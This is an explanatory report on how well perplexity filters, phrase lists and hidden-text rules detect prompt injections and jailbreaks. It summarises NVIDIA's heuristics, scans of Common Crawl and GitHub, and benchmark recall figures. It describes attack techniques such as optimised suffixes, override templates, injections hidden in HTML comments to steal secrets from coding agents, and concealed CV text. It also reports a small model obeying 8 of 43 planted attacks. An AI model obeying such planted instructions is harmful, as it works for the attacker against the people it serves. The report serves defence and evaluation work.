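| Equally long jailbreak in less predictable prose | 1,800 | 60 | 30 | 120 | Passes |
| Short request with an optimised suffix | 250 | 900 | 0.3 | 6,000 | Second check flags it |
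| Polite email asking for the sales figures | 150 | 30 | 5 | 45 | Passes |

High perplexity lowers the score on the first check and raises it on the second. NVIDIA's general remark that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity therefore fits only the second check. The first can work only if many jailbreaks have low perplexity. Neither check helps detect the polite email, because it is short and normally written.

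### Where the thresholds come from

NVIDIA set the first threshold using jailbreaks from several public collections, including AdvBench. The other prompts came from the same collections, with 1,000 ordinary instructions added. Their scores on the first check were as follows:

| Length ÷ perplexity | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter score below | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Half score below | 47.32 | 2.40 |
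| Three quarters score below | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Highest | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

Jailbreaks generally score higher than other prompts, but the two groups overlap a great deal, and the highest-scoring prompt isn't a jailbreak. The threshold of 89.79 is the mean score of the jailbreaks. A minority of very high scores pulls this mean far above the median, so most jailbreaks fall below the threshold. The check catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of other prompts.

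A developer can choose a different threshold, but judging by the table, none is likely to work very well. A threshold of 47.32 would catch half the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate between 7.44% and 25%. When NVIDIA's staff looked through the false positives, they found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. The formula gives a high score to any long, carefully written instructions.

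NVIDIA reports that the second check detects 49 of 50 GCG attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The detection figure follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold. It generated 50 attacks, measured their perplexity, and used the second-lowest value as the threshold, so 49 of the 50 attacks score at least that high. Any other set of 50 attacks would have given the same detection figure, even if the threshold had come out at 200 and the filter had flagged far more harmless text.

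The figure still gives a rough idea of what to expect from more attacks of the same kind. Another attack generated with the same model and settings would have about a 96% chance (49 in 51) of scoring above the second-lowest of the first 50. This estimate doesn't apply to other search algorithms or to GCG with different settings. The false-positive rate is more informative because the harmless prompts weren't used to set the threshold, but it applies only to prompts like those in NVIDIA's collection.

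### Other languages, source code and speed

NVIDIA intends both checks for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and code. The second check has this problem because GPT-2 learned mostly from English web pages and often predicts other kinds of text badly, which raises their perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, gives the same warning about code, web addresses and mathematics.

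The warning is harder to explain for the first check, because high perplexity lowers the score. A long jailbreak in a language that GPT-2 predicts badly would be more likely to pass the check. Long, repetitive text, such as a configuration file with hundreds of similar lines, could cause false positives. Developers whose users write in languages other than English should therefore test for both missed jailbreaks and false positives.

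Running the language model also takes time. NVIDIA measured average response times for 10 prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, both on an ordinary processor (CPU) and on a graphics processor (GPU):

| Where the check runs | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| On a separate local server | 2,057 ms | 115 ms |
| Inside the application | 3,227 ms | 157 ms |

NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the checks as a fast, cheap alternative to having an LLM judge every prompt, but it gives no timing for the LLM judge. With a GPU, the delay from the checks is small enough for most chat applications. Without one, the user waits an extra two or three seconds before the main model starts, whereas a simple phrase list would be far quicker.

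A company that runs its own model may be able to avoid most of this computation. The model can calculate the probabilities of the input tokens while it processes the prompt, so a careful implementation might need no extra computation, according to the Gemini report. The company would then have to set the threshold for that model and check it again after replacing the model.

NVIDIA recommends running the checks on a separate server in production and inside the application only for testing. If the server fails or takes too long to respond, the library logs the problem and lets the request through. The application receives no error, so unless someone monitors the server, the filter can be down for days without anyone noticing.

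### Later results on readable attacks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that unreadable suffixes are still easy to detect if the attacker optimises them only to make the model comply, partly because such prompts have high perplexity. They don't test a perplexity filter, but the Gemini team tested one on indirect prompt injections. It worked extremely well against an automated attack called Beam Search, which produces unreadable text, but poorly against another called Actor Critic, which produces readable text.

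In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested Jain and colleagues' filter on a much wider range of attacks, using GPT-2 to calculate perplexity. The main test set contained 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts. Only about one in eighteen prompts in the attack collections used to build it were GCG attacks. The others included role-play prompts, attempts to extract a system prompt, and plain harmful requests.

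The filter had a recall of 9.1% and a precision of 15.3%, which means it flagged about 930 harmless prompts, or 9.7% of them. A harmless prompt was slightly more likely to trigger the filter than a malicious one, so flagging the same number of prompts at random would have worked better on this mixture. The test was not entirely fair to the filter, because some of the missed prompts were plain harmful requests, which it lets through by design.

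The filter did even worse on a second test set, where it detected only one of 376 malicious prompts (0.3% recall). Many of these prompts were readable role-play jailbreaks. The accuracy that Zizzo and colleagues report implies that the filter also flagged roughly 1,500 of the 10,327 harmless prompts, or about 15%. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would flag even more harmless prompts.

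Perplexity filters for document collections also struggle because some genuine documents are very hard to predict. *Someone Hid It* (2026) examines an attack that alters a document to manipulate an LLM-based search system, and compares the altered documents with the original collections of about 50,000 documents each. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but none scored above the highest-scoring genuine document, and most didn't reach the top 100. Deleting the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would therefore usually remove only genuine ones.

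## What do pattern filters find in real web pages and code repositories?

Researchers have used lists of nearly 4,000 phrases to search web pages and GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, and checked the matches. About half the matches on the web were prompt injections, compared with about 6% on GitHub. The GitHub researchers then switched from phrases to searching for text that an AI agent receives but a human reader can't see.

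### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues took most of their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They judged that trained detectors and perplexity filters would take too much computation for so many pages, so they used the single-pass Aho–Corasick search with their list of 3,963 phrases.

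The researchers also searched for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses and so find servers that no page links to. These results contain only matches, so they can't show how common injections are.

| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
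| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

A match counted as confirmed only if the text worked as an instruction to a model or agent, so a tutorial quoting an attack didn't qualify. The researchers recorded each match's location on the page and 1,000 characters of context, then grouped matches where both were the same. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what the common harmless cases looked like, and gave the same label to matches with similar surroundings. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then reviewed any matches that were still unclear individually. Labeling matches together made the work feasible, but one wrong label can affect many matches.

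Khodayari and colleagues treated matches in HTTP headers differently. Headers are technical information that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display. The researchers counted every header match as an injection because standard headers have no reason to contain such phrases. This assumption is sensible, since people don't publish tutorials in headers and most of the matching fields had names like "X-AI" and "X-LLM".

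The decision greatly affects the result, however, because headers account for 7,887 of the 15,387 confirmed injections. Without them, the confirmed share falls from 49% to 32% overall, and from 43% to 30% on Common Crawl. If an application extracts only a page's text, its model never receives the headers, so 30% is a better guide for its filter. That figure is still rough because text extraction also discards comments and metadata.

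Google's threat intelligence team ran a similar search of Common Crawl for popular signatures, described in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Most matches were harmless, and many of those were in research papers, educational posts and security articles. The team therefore had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. Google doesn't give a percentage, but "most" fits the Common Crawl figures with or without headers.

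A confirmed injection isn't necessarily hostile. Khodayari and colleagues sorted theirs by purpose, allowing more than one per injection:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Making AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

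Another 2,632 told the model to ignore its instructions, with no clear purpose. When a site owner tells a visiting agent not to reuse a biography, the text counts as prompt injection because it gives orders to someone else's agent, but many developers wouldn't want to block the page for it.

Few of these injections would have worked. The researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, and 0.2% on the full server response including headers. About a quarter of the full-response runs ended in an error, typically because the input was too long, which makes the 0.2% figure artificially low. Small models reading plain text followed the injection most often, in 8% of runs. The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to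 the missing markup, which would have shown the model that the page's author had hidden the instruction.

### The 54 templates

Many of the confirmed injections differ by only a few words. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them by shared vocabulary into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of cases. The ten templates that appear on the most pages are all commands to ignore or disregard earlier instructions, in nearly the textbook wording. OWASP's one regular expression for instruction override matches seven of the ten as printed, and those seven account for about 65% of the confirmed injections.

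Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders can achieve a great deal by targeting these templates, and that the problem is easier because 99% of the injections directly override the model's task. Their method doesn't fully support this, because they built the phrase list largely from known override, role-change and extraction attacks, and so mostly found overrides. Their search would have missed a page that politely asks the reader's assistant to recommend a particular hotel and doesn't mention earlier instructions.

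The study therefore measures how often a match is an injection, but it can't measure recall, the share of all injections that the list finds. If the pages contained another 1,000 injections worded differently, the list would have found 94% of the total. If they contained another 100,000, it would have found 13%, and every number in the study would be the same. The researchers call their count a lower bound and say the search may miss implicit requests, disguised text, other languages and new wording. It also misses text inside images and any page that a site shows only to AI agents.

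A few websites also contribute heavily to the repetition. One template appears 1,463 times on two hosts, and another appears 1,262 times on a single host. On Common Crawl, site operators wrote 80.6% of the confirmed injections, and an operator can create hundreds of cases by adding one line to a shared page layout. Of the 999 hosts with a match, 285 (29%) had a confirmed injection.

A fixed phrase list can keep catching some injections, because many site owners copy stock wording and leave it in place. In the study, 65.8% of the affected pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier already contained an injection.

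*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a phrase search can overlook. It examines 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ, searching for hidden text rather than specific phrases. Its rules flag text smaller than about 4 points, text nearly the same colour as its background, and text in the file that barely shows on the page. About 2% of the CVs trigger a rule. GPT-5 then classifies the hidden text as either an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

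This procedure flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1% of the total, with an estimated precision of 86.1%. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction. Instead, the applicants had hidden lists of skills or made-up experience, which look the same as honest CV content once software has extracted the text. In a separate test on 100 CVs with hidden injections, the trained detector PromptGuard found 5% and the LLM judge PromptArmor found 7%, both reading only the extracted text.

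It is debatable whether a hidden list of skills is prompt injection. Applicants were already hiding such lists to fool keyword searches in 2019, before employers commonly used language models. If prompt injection has to include an instruction, the count drops to roughly 140 CVs, or about one in 1,400. A phrase list could in principle find some of those, but not the rest.

### Phrases on GitHub

Prompt injection can do more harm on GitHub than on most websites because many projects there let AI agents read what strangers write. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request), and contributors propose code changes in pull requests. Agents sort the issues and review the changes, and some can run commands or hold credentials for the project.

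Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, first tried the web study's method. They built a list of 3,721 phrases in much the same way and searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments. After removing the output of AI review tools and anything that repository owners had written, they had 123 candidates. They read all of them and rejected 116:

| What the match was | Number |
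|---|---|
| Ordinary English that happened to contain a listed phrase | 53 |
| Vulnerability reports and security discussions quoting an attack | 29 |
| Tests of input-cleaning code and injection detectors | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists and games | 22 |

The remaining seven give a precision of 5.7%. With so few candidates, the precision over a longer period could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%.

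By Nakibly and Babo's own count, 41 of the 116 false matches were people discussing, quoting or testing prompt injection, although they later describe all 116 that way. The largest group, 53 coincidental matches, came from loose phrases such as "new instructions" and "return exactly", which a more careful list could leave out. Even if leaving them out removed all 53 and no real matches, 63 of the remaining 70 matches would still be false. The security discussions are harder to remove because they contain actual attack text.

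### Searching for hidden text instead

Nakibly and Babo then searched GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which are passages marked so that browsers don't display them. A maintainer reading an issue on the website sees an ordinary bug report, while an agent that reads the raw text also receives the hidden comment. The rule flags these comments regardless of their wording or language. It skips code blocks, because GitHub displays their contents in full, and ignores the standard markers that known apps and bots leave behind.

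The rule ran on a single laptop-class computer at about 4,300 items a second, so all 142.7 million items would take roughly nine hours. The later steps took far more work:

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Items that a fast language model flagged | 34,448 |
| Items that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
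| Items left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Findings that reviewers validated | 2,281 |
| Attacks among those findings | 43 |

Hidden text alone is weak evidence. Only about one in 2,150 of the items that contained it became a validated finding, and one in 114,000 was an attack. Most of the hidden text was notes to human editors, disabled passages and markers for software tools. An application that rejected every issue with an HTML comment would reject 3.4% of all items, nearly all of them harmless.

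The template check is needed because GitHub copies a project's templates into new issues and pull requests. These templates often include guidance in HTML comments, which the detector treats as text hidden by the person filing the item. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with old and current versions of each project's templates, and found that 7,890 of the 13,141 items had no hidden text except what came from a template.

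Language models narrowed the search, but manual review was still needed. Of the 1,019 items labelled "attack" before that review, only 32 were attacks, and another 101 were projects' own notes to their agents, which often read like orders. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that had a different label. The models had been given the title and the hidden text, but little information about the project or the author. Identifying an attack often depends on that information, because a comment telling an agent to skip an issue is configuration if it came from the project, but may be an attack if it came from a stranger.

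Most of the 2,281 findings were benign. In 1,519 of them, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example with a hidden note that claims a task for one agent so that others leave it alone. Another 374 influenced what an AI tool wrote, such as a request to review code in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. The remaining 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, sixteen to use the agent for the attacker's own purposes, and eight to fake its verdict on an issue or a code change. Nine of the attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that those attackers had studied the project's configuration.

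Nakibly and Babo describe concealment as a far more selective signal than keywords. That is true of their whole process, which combines the concealment rule with two language models, a template check and 5,251 manual reviews. The rule alone is much less selective than a phrase list. Its main advantage is that it can find attacks whose wording nobody has thought to list.

The rule's main weakness is that it can't detect instructions an attacker writes openly in the title or body of an issue, so 43 is a lower bound. The search also left out code and commit messages (the short notes that accompany code changes), and nobody reviewed the hidden text that the first model rejected. But the search probably missed little by covering only HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo checked two million README files, the introductory pages of projects, for HTML comments and other hiding methods, and 105 of the 107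 projects with findings had used HTML comments. Invisible characters appeared in 1,777 of the files, nearly always for legitimate reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling.

*ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a filter for CVs, reports the same weakness. The filter caught 94.4% of the attacks in the project's own test set, and every attack it missed was visible to a human reader. *ResumeShield* calls this a dilemma for attackers, who can avoid the filter only by letting a person see the instruction. That may deter a job applicant whose CV a recruiter will eventually read, but it offers less protection on GitHub, where an agent may receive an issue before any maintainer has looked at it.

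A filter for hidden text also has to run before the application converts the document to plain text, because the conversion discards font sizes, colours and comment markers. Such a filter could be useful on the web, where about 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' study were invisible to readers. But the researchers found those injections by searching for phrases, so the figure may not apply to injections with other wording.

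### Removing the comments

An application can also delete hidden text without deciding whether it is an attack. According to *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and pull request comments before passing the text to its coding agent.

Nakibly and Babo tested the effect by replaying the 43 attacks offline. Five models each received every item twice, once with the HTML comments and once without, for 430 runs in total. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted and had four simulated tools, so it could request a command but nothing would run. They counted a response as compliant if the model performed the injected action when the comments were present but not when they were removed.

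OpenAI's small, fast model gpt-5.6-luna complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), and the other four models complied with none. With the comments removed, no model complied with any attack.

The last result was almost entirely predictable. All 43 attacks came from HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the instructions, and the definition of compliance already excluded anything a model did without them. The comparison still confirms that the hidden text caused the eight successes. It provides no evidence about attacks in visible text, which this filter would leave unchanged.

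The attacks' low success rate against the other models also needs qualification. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs with comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none in 16. In those runs the models didn't obey the attacker, but they didn't sort the issue either. Each model gave only one response per item, and real agents have different prompts and safeguards. The team also chose current models, while some projects may use older or smaller ones. Small, fast models like the one that complied are a natural choice for agents that run on every new issue.

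About 98% of the validated findings were not attacks, and removing every comment would delete instructions for reviewers and notes that projects use to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend deleting hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write. GitHub partly does this by hiding comments from its agent if their writers lack permission to change the project's code. Filtering by author would have stopped most of the 43 attacks. However, 13 came from the repository owner's own account, so an agent that trusts the owner would still read them. Eleven of those were identical bait issues with instructions for any visiting agent to promote the owner's projects.

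### Why the same method did better on the web

Some of the gap between 49% and 6% comes from how the two teams counted. More than half of the confirmed injections on the web were in HTTP headers, which have no equivalent in GitHub issues. Excluding headers lowers the web figure from 49% to 32%. Repetition may also have raised the web figure, since the same sentence from one operator can be counted hundreds of times.

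The teams also started from different material. Before counting their candidates, Nakibly and Babo removed everything that repository owners had written. The closest equivalent on the web is text by site operators, who wrote four fifths of the confirmed injections on Common Crawl. If Khodayari and colleagues had excluded that text, they would have lost most of their true matches but probably far fewer of their false ones, because tutorials and news articles also appear on sites that contain no injections.

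Their definitions of a true match also differed. Khodayari and colleagues counted a notice telling AI systems not to reuse a page as true if it addressed a model directly. In the GitHub phrase test, notices against AI counted as false. These notices were among the 22 miscellaneous matches, and counting all 22 as true would have raised precision only to 24%.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what people write on GitHub. Developers there build and test filters that look for these phrases, include attack text in vulnerability reports, and often write instructions for software. Real attacks are rare by comparison, so the same phrase can be good evidence of an injection on a shopping site but poor evidence in a bug report.

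## Which attacks do pattern filters catch and miss on test sets?

Unlike the searches of the web and GitHub, a test set contains a known number of attacks, so it can be used to measure recall, the share of attacks a filter catches. Published recall for pattern rules on mixed test sets ranges from 14% to 69%, and one set of rules scored 2% on one test and 98% on another.

Most of these results come from small preprints that propose a different detector and use pattern rules as the baseline. Their authors have little reason to write especially good rules, so some of the low scores may reflect a lack of effort. Each preprint also uses its own rules and attacks, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which filter is better.

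### Four rule sets

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 handwritten patterns covering 10 categories of attack. The test texts came from public collections in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Corll counted only attempts to take control of the model as attacks, such as overriding its instructions or extracting its prompt, and left out requests that were harmful but didn't attempt this. The patterns caught 14.1% of the attacks (recall), and 99.2% of the texts they flagged were attacks (precision).

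Corll's own detector is a linear classifier that adds up learned weights for fragments of three to five characters. In a set of 524 texts, it caught 96% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2, a small trained detector from Meta, caught 44% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14 harmless texts.

Corll lists the patterns' result alongside these two as if it came from the same 524 texts, but the percentages don't match that set. It contains 248 attacks, so a recall of 14.1% means the patterns caught 35. Their precision would then be 100% with no false flags and 97.2% with one. The reported precision of 99.2% is possible at that recall only with at least about 830 attacks. Both percentages would fit the 5,000-text corpus that Corll built for the classifier, with about 352 of its 2,496 attacks caught and three false flags. Corll doesn't confirm this, and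 leaves the patterns' error counts blank. A gap as wide as 14% to 96% would probably remain in a comparison on identical texts, but these figures can't be treated as one.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested a regular-expression filter on 659 synthetic records written by a language model. Each record pairs a user's question with a retrieved document, and 311 of the documents contain an attack. The filter caught 68.8% of the attacks and flagged 12.9% of the harmless records. Rai's proposed detector, a small language model trained on records from the same generator, caught 99.4% of the attacks.

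Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools, and the filter reads text on its way to the model. Its rule engine normalises and decodes the text, applies 93 regular expressions, and adjusts a score using 50 further terms. It caught 61.1% of 3,479 attacks and flagged 6.0% of 1,521 harmless texts. The audit corrects several claims they made in earlier versions. They had all 5,000 texts available while developing the filter, however, so it may do worse on new material.

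*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes seven new detection techniques and compares some of them with the regular expressions in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's open-source filter. These regular expressions alone caught 63.0% of 8,276 attacks from three published benchmarks, none of which Munirathinam had used to design the rules.

| Rule set | Attacks in the test | Where they came from | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
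|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll, 75 patterns | Unclear | Public collections in four languages | 14.1% | Not given |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 93 expressions | 3,479 | Public collections and their own examples, mostly inside templates | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| Munirathinam, expressions only | 8,276 | Three published benchmarks | 63.0% | None, but only 8 tested |
| Rai, regular-expression filter | 311 | A language model | 68.8% | 12.9% |

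### The same rules on different tests

Munirathinam ran the same expressions on several other collections as well, which shows how much of a recall figure comes from the test:

| Test set | Kind of attack | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | Short prompts, mostly reworded attacks | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in an agent's tool results | 17 of 35 | 48.6% |
| Garak | Prompts from an automated vulnerability scanner | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% |
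| Liu and colleagues | Five attack templates | 128 of 200 | 64.0% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in an agent's tool results | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% |
| LLMail-Inject | Entries in an email attack challenge | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% |

Munirathinam attributes the two extremes to wording. Most attacks in the LLMail-Inject sample are direct commands to override instructions, which the rules explicitly target, while most deepset attacks express the same idea in other words.

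The average score on the set from Liu and colleagues obscures this difference. The set has 40 attacks for each of five templates. Two templates contain a command to ignore earlier instructions, and the rules caught all 80 of those attacks. The other three plant a task without such a command: one just adds the task, one puts special characters such as line breaks before it, and one falsely states that the model has already finished its original task. The rules caught 16 of 40 attacks (40%) for each of these three. The published 64% is the average across all five templates. With one template that contains the command and four that don't, the same catch rates would have averaged 52%.

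Rai's attacks probably resembled the filter's rules from the start. The description of the data generator includes an example of an embedded attack, a clause containing the textbook phrase. Rai also reports that the generator used a limited range of attack techniques and mostly varied the surrounding documents. A list of well-known phrases should do fairly well on such data.

In the traffic-classification system built by Apurba and colleagues, the rules and the test attacks are closer still. Several of its ten expressions look for statements that network traffic is harmless, which is the result an attacker would want from this system. The eight sentences stored for its similarity check paraphrase the five attacks in the test. A high detection rate on that test would be weak evidence that the filter catches attacks someone else wrote. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*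 (2026), a study of attacks on contract review, avoids this problem by drawing its five expressions from public attack vocabulary before scoring any text.

Putting an attack inside a template can raise recall even when the attack itself stays the same. Of the 5,000 texts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited, about two thirds consist of another text inside one of five fixed templates that imitate an exchange with a tool. Four of the templates appear only around attacks, and each of those four contains a suspicious expression of its own. When they compared 2,493 of these attacks with the same attacks outside the template, the rule engine caught 67.6% with the template and 42.6% without it.

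A rule that flags any text beginning with one of the four attack frames caught 72.8% of all attacks with no false flags. It caught more than the rule engine's 93 expressions, even though it checks only the frame and not the attack itself. Removing the frames and the duplicates lowered the engine's recall from 61.1% to 43.5%. The lower figure is the better guide to attacks from other sources, although the remaining texts were also available during development.

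### Making the rules broader

A developer can raise recall by letting each rule match more wording, but this usually produces more false flags. A second rule module in Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system may be an example. It caught 83.5% of attacks but flagged 52.7% of harmless texts.

On texts without a frame, however, the two rule sets performed almost identically. In the matched pairs, the second module caught 43.6% of attacks and flagged 6.0% of harmless texts, compared with 42.6% and 5.8% for the first. But it flagged all 747 harmless texts that had a neutral frame. It reacted to text that describes a tool call, which would make it nearly useless in an application where such text is routine.

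Munirathinam broadened the rules more successfully with sequence alignment, a method biologists use to find related stretches in DNA and proteins. The detector compares a text with 187 stored attack phrases. It adds three points for each identical word and two for each word from the same group of synonyms, and subtracts one for each unrelated, extra or missing word. An exact copy of a three-word attack scores nine points. If the attacker replaces all three words with listed synonyms, the text still scores six, whereas an ordinary regular expression would miss it.

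Adding this detector raised the number of deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false flags among 56 harmless prompts. On NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless prompts that use words typical of attacks, false flags rose from 3 to 13. The combination still missed 46 deepset attacks, so a list of synonyms covers only some of the ways people reword an attack.

### Results by type of attack

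The figures below come from different filters and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. "Combined" means Munirathinam's expressions plus sequence alignment and a detector for changes in writing style.

| Type of attack | Recall | Filter and source |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit override commands | About 92% on average, from 78.5% to 100% | Expressions, Munirathinam |
| Theft of data | About 99% on average, from 95.8% to 100% | Expressions, Munirathinam |
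| Theft of data | 91.5% of 424 | Rule engine, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş |
| Reworded attacks in short prompts | 1 of 60 | Expressions, Munirathinam |
| Planted tasks with no override command | About 37% on average, from 11.7% to 75.4% | Expressions, Munirathinam |
| Pretence that the original task is finished | 16 of 40 | Expressions, Munirathinam |
| Business-style requests to steal data, change role or misuse tools | 18 of 18 | Combined, Munirathinam |
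| Business-style override | 3 of 6 | Combined, Munirathinam |
| Business-style request for the system prompt | 1 of 6 | Combined, Munirathinam |
| Requests for abusive text framed as another task | 0% | Expressions, Munirathinam |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 90.8% of 588 | Pattern scores combined across the conversation, Corll |
| Forged chat-format markers | No separate figure in these papers | |
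| Attacks in languages other than English | No separate figure in these papers | |

Pattern filters succeed most clearly on stock override commands. InjecAgent has a basic version of each attack and an "enhanced" version that adds an explicit override command. Munirathinam's rules caught 38.8% of the basic attacks that ask an agent to take a harmful action, and at least 78.5% of the enhanced attacks. The attacker wants the same action in both versions, but the enhanced version adds the kind of command the rules look for.

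Corll also considers patterns excellent at finding known attack templates, but doesn't report recall for them separately. The 99.2% precision suggests that such rules seldom flag ordinary text by mistake, but it doesn't show how many of the templates in circulation the rules cover.

The high figures for data theft should be read with some caution. Munirathinam attributes them to distinctive details such as account identifiers and web addresses the attacker controls. But the email in Willison's example, which asks an assistant to forward sales figures, needs only an ordinary email address. The second result, from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, may be too high because it includes many framed copies.

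Forged messages are harder to assess. A rule that looks for a model's chat markers should catch an exact copy of them, but none of these tests has separate results for such attacks. The closest evidence comes from the tool data, where two of the frames include a line presented as a system message. The rule engine caught only about 54% of the attacks in each. It caught 93% in another frame, which instead contains a note that a policy override has been accepted. A forged message therefore seems to trigger the filter only when it contains wording that a rule covers.

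According to Munirathinam, pattern matching can detect at most 35% to 45% of planted tasks that contain no override command. Individual benchmark results range from 11.7% to 75.4%, which is too wide a spread to support such a precise limit. They do support the weaker claim that recall falls sharply when an attack reads like a normal request.

The requests for abusive text come from a part of Garak that hides them inside a harmless-looking task. Munirathinam considers them outside an input filter's scope and would leave them to an output check. A developer who wants to block jailbreaks as well as injections may still count the 0% as a shortcoming of the filter.

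### Attacks that read like ordinary business text

To test less obvious attacks, Munirathinam generated 50 business documents, including emails, meeting notes and wiki pages, and gave 30 of them an instruction written in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The combined filter caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It did worst on requests to reveal the system prompt and on overrides, which Munirathinam says read most like legitimate requests from the people running the system.

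All 30 attacks in the test come from only eight templates. These cover five types of attack, so at least two types have only one basic wording. If the filter caught all six attacks of one type, it may have matched the same sentence in six different documents. The result also doesn't show what the regular expressions would have caught without sequence alignment.

The third part of the filter, which looks for changes in writing style, caught none of the 30 attacks when Munirathinam ran it by itself. It divides a document into overlapping sections of 50 tokens, measures features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, and flags the document if neighbouring sections differ too much. A planted instruction has a different author from the rest of the document, so its style should differ too. In the same test, the detector flagged two harmless wiki pages because the change from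 a list to prose looked like a change of author.

In an earlier test, on documents Munirathinam had designed with the new detectors in mind, the style detector and the regular expressions together caught all 30 attacks. Those attacks were commands in capital letters, surrounded by calm business prose. Munirathinam presents the change as a fall from a perfect score to zero, but this overstates the detector's decline, because the regular expressions alone had caught 24 of the earlier 30. The later result still shows that the detector was no use against attacks that matched the tone of the surrounding text, because its threshold was suited to text that stood out.

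Rai tested a regular-expression filter on 120 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair contain the same sentence, which is a legitimate instruction in one and an attack in the other. For example, a command to delete earlier output could belong in a software manual but not in a news article. The filter classified both documents correctly in 17.5% of pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. The shared sentence matches the same rules in both documents, so the filter could tell them apart only by their other text.

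Some hostile text contains no instructions. Rai also ran the filter on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark in which an attacker adds false facts to a document collection so that the model gives a wrong answer. The filter flagged none of them. A fluent passage that misstates the number of episodes in a television series contains nothing for a pattern rule to match. Such a passage also isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, so an application that needs protection from false documents has to check facts another way.

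### Other languages and longer conversations

A pattern written for an English phrase won't match its translation, so English rules should miss most attacks in other languages. Munirathinam lists this as a known weakness of regular expressions, but none of the papers covered here measures it. Corll tested texts in four languages but didn't report the patterns' recall for each language.

However, language alone is unlikely to explain Corll's low recall. About three quarters of the attacks in the 5,000-text corpus are in English. If the patterns were tested on a similar mix and missed every attack in the other three languages, they would have caught only about 19% of the English attacks.

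An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages that each look only slightly suspicious. Averaging the messages' scores doesn't help much. If every message scores 0.3, the average is 0.3 after one message or twenty, even though twenty suspicious messages in a row are much stronger evidence of an attack. In *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), Corll instead takes the highest message score and raises it based on how persistent the suspicious messages are and how many attack categories they match.

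This method caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. The attacks came from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of user chats. The two sources may differ in other ways that make the attacks easier to pick out. Corll's summary of the results gives no recall for the same patterns applied to one message at a time, so the gain from combining scores is unknown. If no message matches a pattern, the method has no scores to combine.

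## Do trained detectors do better than pattern rules?

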